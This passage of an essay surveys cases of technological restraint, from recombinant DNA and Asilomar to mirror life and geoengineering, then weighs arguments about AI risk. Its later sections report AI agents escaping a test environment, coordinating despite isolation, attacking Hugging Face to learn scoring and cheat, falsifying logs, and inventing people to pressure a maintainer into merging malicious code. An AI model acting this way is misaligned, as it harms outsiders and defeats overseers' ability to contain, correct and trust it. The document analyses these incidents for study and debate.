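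Combining DNA from different species soon became much easier. Herbert Boyer, in San Francisco, had an enzyme that left cut DNA with "sticky" ends, so pieces from different organisms would join by themselves. By mid-1973, he and his colleagues had copied frog DNA inside bacteria. When Boyer described his work at a conference that June, another participant remarked that they could now combine any DNA they wanted. The scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and a slim majority wanted to publish the request.

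The Academy turned to Berg. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The paper acknowledged that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It described a route to harm, since *E. coli* swaps genes with bacteria that cause disease, but nobody knew whether anything dangerous would survive the transfer.

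According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it. One company sent out its enzymes with a notice that customers must not use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council effectively banned the same work.

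About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. Alex Capron, who was there, told NPR he remembers scientists queuing for the payphone to tell colleagues about the latest results (*50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, Michigan Public, 2025). Some participants wouldn't call any experiment hazardous because they feared the pause would become permanent. Others feared governments would ban the whole field if scientists didn't regulate it themselves.

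Berg later said the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. The biologist Sydney Brenner added the idea of breeding bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four grades.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
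|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacterial species that don't normally swap genes | No sucking liquids up by mouth, cabinets to contain sprays |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus genes into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could make a microbe severely harmful | Airlocks, showers on leaving, bacteria tested to make sure they can't spread |

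The scientists agreed not to do some experiments even in the safest laboratories. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than 10 litres of anything that might make a harmful product.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines. An early draft was so lax that 48 biologists signed a protest, and the NIH tightened it before issuing the final version in mid-1976. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the lab. The NIH had no legal power over anyone it didn't employ or fund, but it funded most of the work and could withdraw the money. Even so, a team in San Francisco broke the rules in 1977 by copying the rat insulin gene with a carrier that the NIH hadn't yet approved. The team then destroyed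 the results and started again.

Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the feared superbugs wouldn't appear, and the NIH began moving experiments into lower grades. So the warning was largely a false alarm, though it did fairly little harm. The moratorium lasted only seven months, and the guidelines appeared about 16 months later. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and American patients could buy it four years later. In terms of the earlier formula for waiting, the delay was short, and scientists used it to reduce both the danger and their uncertainty about it. But in a 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, a history of science magazine, Berg said that the call had been right at the time but that he didn't know whether he would make it again.

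Critics complained that the meeting covered how to do the research safely but not whether to do it. The organisers invited a member of Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, but when he couldn't come, they rejected the junior colleague he suggested. They also left out biological warfare, which a new treaty seemed to have dealt with. At the time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, whose scientists later engineered bacteria to resist several antibiotics, one of the kinds of experiment that Berg's letter had asked everyone to defer.

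In *Taking responsibility*, the historian of science Hurlbut (2025) argues that the meeting's real legacy was scientific self-regulation in general, which protected scientists' independence for a while but eventually made people distrust them. That is hard to test. When Europeans turned against genetically modified crops in the 1990s, for instance, mad cow disease had just given them another reason to distrust official assurances about food.

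About 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. They included policymakers, artists and many young researchers, but they issued no joint statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that they drafted 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of those present. One condemns biological weapons, and another proposes questions to ask before releasing engineered organisms into the environment.

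A repeat of 1975 was unlikely. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that only a tiny number of people could do the work then, but the tools are now cheap and widespread. He also no longer thinks researchers alone should decide. The 2025 participants had a recent example of how easily someone can undo a precaution. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month a user had added them back and posted the altered model online.

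### Cloned and edited children

Dolly the sheep was born 30 years ago, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody has cloned a person. The company Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence. Many countries forbid reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, and the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning isn't binding.

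The difficulty of cloning primates has probably deterred more people from trying to clone humans than the law has. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They got two healthy babies from 79 embryos made with cells from a foetus. When they used cells from adult monkeys, as copying a living person would require, they transferred 181 embryos and got two babies, both of which soon died.

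There is also little demand for human cloning. Infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and few of them would rather have a copy of one parent. Companies do clone animals when people want copies. Owners pay about $50,000 for a copy of a dead dog, and breeders clone champion polo ponies. They accept failed pregnancies and dead newborns that no doctor could accept in people. So the human case shows only that restraint holds when a technology is dangerous, widely condemned and of little use.

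Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit, is a harder test of restraint because some parents would want it. By 2015 scientists had a cheap and fairly precise editing tool, CRISPR. That December the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

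Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, trying to disable a gene so that they would resist HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics already knew how to stop a father from passing it on, so the girls gained very little for the risk. He hadn't reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people either, and the edits may not have reached every cell. A third edited child was born in 2019. At the end of that year a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

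A few American scientists had known about He's plans and hadn't reported them. Afterwards, almost everyone condemned him. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium. Since 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime in China. In 2020, the ethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues looked for the policies of more than 100 countries. They found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, though five of those allowed exceptions.

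Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that countries have converged on this restraint without any explicit agreement, even though genetic engineering could make them more competitive. The claim about competitiveness overstates what anyone can do at present. Thousands of genetic variants each influence intelligence very slightly, and nobody knows how to edit enough of them safely. Editing embryos to prevent disease also has only a narrow benefit, because couples using IVF can usually test their embryos and choose one without the faulty gene. Doctors can also edit some cells after birth, as a team in Philadelphia did in 2025 for a baby with a deadly liver disorder.

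Since 2025 several companies have nevertheless set out to edit embryos. Preventive raised about $30 million, partly from Sam Altman, and Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have similar plans. Preventive says it is only doing research and won't start a pregnancy unless it can show that editing is safe. American law currently prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had been looking at countries with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations had called for a ten-year moratorium. A start-up with private money and a clinic abroad depends much less on regulators and a good reputation than those organisations' members do.

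### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses in ways that might make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to recognise dangerous strains early or prepare vaccines. If an altered virus escaped, it could start a pandemic. Influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in January 2012, after two teams had done such work on bird flu. The pause lasted about a year.

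The American government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped funding experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects at first, but officials later allowed ten of them to continue. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a panel that reviewed proposals one at a time, but funding agencies sent the panel only a handful of projects in the next few years.

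In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new halt. His order cut off federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a stricter policy. They missed the 120-day deadline. Meanwhile the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and researchers complained that they couldn't tell what the rule covered.

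Officials had leverage because they funded research, as they had in 1976, but a funder can stop only the research it pays for. Deciding what to stop was the bigger difficulty. The Asilomar scientists had sorted experiments into grades, so people who disagreed about one grade could still accept the rest. A pause that depends on whether research is "dangerous" leaves officials to settle the main disagreement project by project. The work had also begun long before the pauses, so every definition of dangerous research threatened some existing laboratory's work.

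### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands, and life on Earth almost always uses the same one. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. In principle, someone could build a mirror bacterium entirely from the opposite forms.

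A mirror bacterium might be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders by their shape, and the enzymes that break invaders down fit molecules of the usual handedness, so the bacterium could multiply in people, animals or plants without provoking much of a response. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and once it had spread through soil or water, nobody could remove it.

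Some of this may be wrong, since parts of the immune system might still work and the bacterium might find too little food to spread far. But the warning identifies a specific property that earlier technologies lacked and explains how it would cause harm, which Taleb and his colleagues never managed to do for modified crops.

The warning is also more believable because some of the scientists who gave it had something to lose. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a grant to work towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. She and others who had pursued the idea were criticising their own research.

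Giving up mirror bacteria means losing few benefits. The main practical attraction of mirror biology is medicines that last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down, and chemists can make mirror molecules without making a living cell. The scientists therefore asked colleagues not to create mirror organisms and funders not to fund the attempt, but did not ask for limits on most work with mirror molecules. Kurzweil recommended this kind of narrow relinquishment for self-replicating machines.

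Institutions have responded quickly compared with the earlier cases. Researchers held an international conference on the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and a committee that advises UNESCO on bioethics has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists still disagree about how close to a living cell their work should come. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make the medicines much easier to produce, but building one would also complete one of the hardest steps towards a mirror bacterium.

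Mirror life is the clearest recent case of scientists holding back from a technology before they could build it. They thought it was at least a decade away, so no company had built a business on it and no army relied on it. That made it easy to give up, but the decision is still untested, because it was made less than two years ago and nobody could have created mirror life in that time. Scientists who observed the moratorium on recombinant DNA, by contrast, gave up experiments they could have done that week.

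### Solar geoengineering

Spraying fine particles into the stratosphere would reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts roughly estimates the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. The particles could also change rainfall or damage the ozone layer. If people stopped spraying suddenly after many years, the warming that the particles had offset would return very fast.

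For decades most climate scientists avoided geoengineering, partly because they feared studying it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing for research. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts, so one eminent scientist could do much to end a taboo.

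Outdoor experiments, however, have met opposition. Harvard researchers designed one called SCoPEx, in which a balloon 20 kilometres up would release up to about two kilograms of a mineral such as chalk and measure how it spread. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups, and the project's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

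Two kilograms of chalk would have done no harm. The opponents worried, reasonably, about where the research would lead, because people are more likely to use a technology that scientists have shown to work. But they also opposed experiments because nobody had proved the technology safe, and AI Impacts notes that this proof was missing because people had opposed experiments. The scientists at Asilomar had avoided this problem by letting the safest work go ahead and asking for research into the hazards.

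Companies have been less hesitant. In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking permission. Mexico responded by announcing a ban. Iseman has said *Termination Shock*, a novel by Neal Stephenson, who also wrote *Snow Crash*, helped to inspire him. In the novel, a Texan billionaire starts firing sulphur into the stratosphere on his own. Iseman's company, Make Sunsets, now sells "cooling credits". It has released far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate, but Stardust, a company founded in 2023 by former Israeli government scientists, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own particle and a way of spraying it. Stardust says it would work only for governments.

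These companies might exist even if SCoPEx had flown. Still, the opposition stopped a small university experiment whose results everyone could have read, and had much less effect on people willing to act without permission or keep their methods private. Britain has since begun paying for small outdoor experiments under public oversight, which seems better than blocking open research or leaving the work to such people.

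### Lists of technologies left unbuilt

A handful of famous cases can't show how often restraint works. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has tried to gather broader evidence. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. His examples include Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radiological weapons that the great powers considered and abandoned, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. The full list had about 160 candidates, though he said many needed much more investigation.

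Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because arms races are easier to remember than technologies that were never built, which leave little trace. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests.

The list is too mixed to support that conclusion very well. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it, and investors neglected mechanical sawmills in England because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas counts both as delays, but neither involved a decision about danger. The Soviet Union dropped its early version of the internet largely because ministries were fighting each other, and its citizens were probably worse off as a result.

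Many of the other technologies weren't worth pursuing. American engineers worked on a nuclear-powered bomber for about 15 years, but by the time President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, missiles could do the job better. Project West Ford, which Maas also lists, was a plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The United States launched the needles in 1963, then lost interest because communications satellites worked better. Maas admits that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some cases and that treaties or concern about risk were decisive in only a few. If so, the number of technologies that people gave up because they were dangerous could be much smaller than 160, which counts all the unbuilt and delayed ones. There is also no matching list of dangerous technologies that people built, so nobody can calculate a success rate from either number.

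AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* deals with part of this problem by using a stricter definition. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. That excludes the nuclear bomber and leaves very few properly studied cases. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. About a dozen more, including human genetic engineering and airships, have not yet been investigated.

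AI Impacts draws some general lessons from these three cases. Strong social norms can hold back even a very valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules could be fined and lose its standing with doctors. Scientists have the most influence while a field is small and a few respected people can shape its norms. Stopping people from using a technology also slows its improvement, because its builders learn from building it. Opponents cite memorable accidents for decades. Norms often don't spread across borders, so France has many reactors while Italy has none.

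AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness of its cases, which is that the benefits were huge for society but may have been small for anyone in a position to act. Cooling the planet would help billions of people without making anyone rich. Pfizer would have saved lives with an earlier vaccine but might not have sold many more doses. If nobody stood to gain much, holding back took little restraint. AI Impacts also considers some of the restraint in the three cases a serious mistake, notably over nuclear power.

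The objection that abandoned technologies weren't worth pursuing is weakest where the technique worked, someone wanted to use it and people still stopped. Recombinant DNA and the paused influenza experiments fit that description, although the recombinant DNA pause lasted only a couple of years. Germline editing partly fits. Human cloning doesn't, because hardly anyone wants it, and mirror life can't until somebody is able to make it. In the cases that fit, the people who stopped generally depended on a funder, a licence or their colleagues' good opinion. They also gave up a fairly specific kind of work and could continue with the rest of their field.

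That dependence is also why restraint has so far not required the constant surveillance Bostrom imagined. Some opponents of a long ban on AI development fear that it would lead to a global police state. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that restrictions on other technologies haven't led to one. Someone who wants to clone a child needs a clinic and trained staff, and governments can regulate those without watching everybody. The comparison would be less reassuring for a technology that people could develop at home.

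How well restraint has to work depends on how much harm one violation can do. AI Impacts observes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were roughly twice as worrying as one, whereas a single very powerful AI system might threaten everyone. The same is true of a mirror bacterium. He Jiankui broke a norm that nearly every other scientist respected, and three children bear the risk. If one laboratory broke a norm against creating mirror life, the other laboratories' compliance would offer little protection.

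## Is the harm from advanced AI plain enough?

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria could name the property that would make the bacteria dangerous. Critics of AI have a harder task, because companies build it to answer questions, write software and make money, and a system that works as intended is usually useful. Some AI apps are harmful by design, such as those that turn ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. But frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, has no harmful purpose. The case against building it has to rest on misuse, ordinary accidents, or loss of control, in which developers can no longer stop a system from pursuing something they don't want.

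### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known argument about loss of control is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The "it" in the title is a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. The argument has four main premises.

1. Developers grow modern AI instead of designing it, and don't understand what they have grown.
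2. Training can't reliably give an AI the goals its developers want.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would prevail over humanity, and people would die as a side effect.
4. Developers couldn't learn from a failure, because nobody would survive the first one.

A "goal" here is whatever outcome a system's behaviour steers towards, so the argument doesn't require AI to have feelings or to hate anyone.

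Soares explains the first premise in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Engineers write a procedure that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system predicts its training data well. They don't choose the numbers or know what most of them do. When ChatGPT began flattering its users too much, OpenAI couldn't fix the problem by correcting a line of code, because no faulty line had caused it. Soares says the company told the model to stop, which largely didn't work. Within days, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Developers can do this without understanding the model, but only if they are still in control.

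Soares supports the second premise by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do so when food was scarce. Their descendants kept the taste and invented junk food. They also invented contraception, which shows that evolution hadn't made them care about having as many children as possible. An observer in the Stone Age couldn't have known this, because people who wanted descendants and people who wanted sex would have behaved much the same way. Soares concludes that a chatbot's helpfulness is no evidence that it will stay helpful once it is much more capable, since a chatbot with odd goals that happen to overlap with helpfulness would look the same.

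By Bayes' theorem, that is correct if good behaviour is equally likely under both theories. But Soares also thinks failures support his theory, such as chatbots encouraging users' delusions even though they would say, if asked, that someone in that state needs sleep. If failures in unfamiliar situations are evidence for his theory, good behaviour in equally unfamiliar situations must be evidence against it, at least a little.

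The third premise is easier to accept if we take "superintelligence" literally, as a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and weapons research. Such a system would have an advantage over people similar to the one people have over other species. People have driven many species to extinction by using their land, without wishing them any harm. The harder questions are whether anyone will build such a system and whether people would have enough warning to correct it.

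The argument also needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a chance of about 41 per cent. That is far from the certainty of the book's title, but hardly anyone would board an aeroplane that had a 41 per cent chance of crashing.

### Can anyone test the theory?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no clear predictions about systems that exist. They founded the automation start-up Mechanize, so they have a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is serious. The chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on why AI would have the wrong goals consists largely of a dialogue between aliens and scenes from an imaginary company. When critics point out that today's AI is mostly friendly, Yudkowsky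 and Soares reply that developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that the same reasoning could be used to suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since a poisoner would bring them too.

Yudkowsky and Soares list some real AI misbehaviour in an online appendix, including blackmail in tests, cheating at programming and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say they would expect this if AI had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human vices, which a model could have picked up from human writing. This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but it isn't very reassuring, because a superintelligence with Hitler's motives would be no safer than one with incomprehensible motives.

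Their criticism of the evolution analogy is better. Evolution could only change genes, which contain far less information than a brain, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI directly. Developers should therefore get something closer to what they train for. Barnett and colleagues compare this to raising a child in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest, who will almost certainly grow up to condemn it too. But children start with human instincts, and direct adjustment only guarantees good results on the examples used in training, not in situations unlike them.

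The main disagreement is about whether people can learn to make AI safe by trial and error. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, and that developers can correct problems at each one, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to young dragons, which will roast their owners when they mature, however slowly they grow, but this analogy isn't evidence about how AI will behave. Gradual progress gives developers more chances to notice a fault, but it helps only if the corrections that work on a weaker system still work on a stronger one, and if the stronger system doesn't behave well merely because it recognises a test.

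Researchers can at least study this by checking whether more capable models stray from their instructions more or less often, and whether a correction made to one generation lasts into the next. Physicists had a much better test in 1939, when they counted the neutrons released by a splitting uranium atom and found more than one, as a chain reaction requires. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mechanism, but they have no comparable measurement.

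### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. In a September 2025 restatement in their newsletter of the same name, they argue that risks and benefits arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Deployment takes years of building products, changing habits and rewriting rules, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

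On this view, people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. A company can restrict what a system has access to, monitor it and require a person to approve important actions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a rapid AI takeover. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including the claim that control is enough.

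The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not of the risks. Replying to him in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they say that the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Software that finds security flaws far faster than people can has been free for years, and defenders have made good use of it. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, than restrict models that rivals can match within months.

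This is a sensible approach to misuse, since better defences help no matter who attacks. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a program that searches for flaws doesn't attack another company unprompted in the middle of a test.

### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, could exploit security flaws. A large group of the agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

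About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

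The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so many long transcripts that they relied heavily on AI to read them, though it was often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR says any other important removals are noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never joined the group METR studied.

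Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident later that month. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

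| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These results don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves a fifth of the time. Some agents found accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left online, so the runs weren't independent, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. AISI had also given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. But in others, agents had the instructions they needed to solve it properly and still acted against outsiders. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that these outsiders were real people.

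These incidents support a modest version of the second premise. Two leading developers had trained their models to behave well but still couldn't count on them to stay within bounds when a task was hard. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. However, the agents had the ordinary aim of completing a task or getting a good score. This fits Soares's claim that AI picks up crude substitutes for what its trainers want. But Barnett and colleagues had also named cheating for a better score as a realistic danger, so the incidents don't show who is right about superintelligence.

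The incidents are a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise. Control also failed at one of the world's richest AI companies, where the agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the test environment meant to contain them. AISI's incident is weaker evidence against control, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had no real-time monitoring system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that complicated systems produce sooner or later. If Perrow is right, control can fail regularly even if it is easy to describe.

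Some evidence points the other way. Human reviewers and ordinary security practice stopped the worst of what AISI's agents attempted. OpenAI's agents never copied themselves out of the company's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, so OpenAI could still switch them off. METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot "and might be the last one we get". Her claim that it was a major warning shot is well supported, but whether it might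 be the last depends on how quickly AI improves and what companies do in the meantime.

### AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

Even an obedient AI could be dangerous if it enabled many more people to do terrible damage. The usual example is someone with little training using a chatbot to make a virus. Nielsen (2025) thinks this danger is more basic than rogue AI, and that people who find rogue AI implausible wrongly dismiss this danger as well.

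Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this directly. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Each could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

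The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent, but that difference could have been due to chance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups said YouTube had been their most useful resource.

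This is the best evidence available, and it suggests that the models of 2025 didn't make novices into competent virologists. But it doesn't show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the participants had no hostile motive to keep them going. One of its funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI companies, but it had no authority over the design. The larger problem is that developers have since released several generations of models.

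*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, though they gained nothing on a test that required long answers about virology. So AI can supply a lot of knowledge that beginners lack, but they still have to carry out laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive. The difficulty of these tasks could become a weaker safeguard if laboratories automate more of the manual work, or if the user is a trained biologist who needs help with only one step.

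### What researchers and the public expect

Surveys can measure how widely people hold these fears, but not whether the fears are right. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers. Another group estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the answers must depend partly on the wording. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

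Forecasters with good records on other subjects, known as superforecasters, were much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while specialists in AI risk gave 3 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. But the superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI was advancing, so they may have underestimated its dangers too. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

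The American public is wary of AI for many reasons besides extinction. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults, half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and most of the others felt both equally. In an earlier Pew survey, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Future of Life Institute found in autumn 2025 that 64 per cent of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and the condition "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with.

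A 5 per cent chance of extinction would be an enormous risk if the number were reliable. But the researchers were giving their own estimates, not measurements, and most of them study how to make AI work rather than what it might do to society. Their answers do show that the worry isn't confined to people outside the field.

### Warnings from the builders

Manufacturers of lead and asbestos products usually played down the danger, whereas AI companies often warn about it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

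These warnings may serve the companies' interests, so they may be weaker evidence than statements against one's own interest normally are. A product that could end the world sounds extremely powerful, which attracts investors and talented employees. Strict rules could also burden small competitors more than the companies that helped to write them. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and the story made headlines. OpenAI released the model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse, so the warning looks like a false alarm, whatever the company's motives were.

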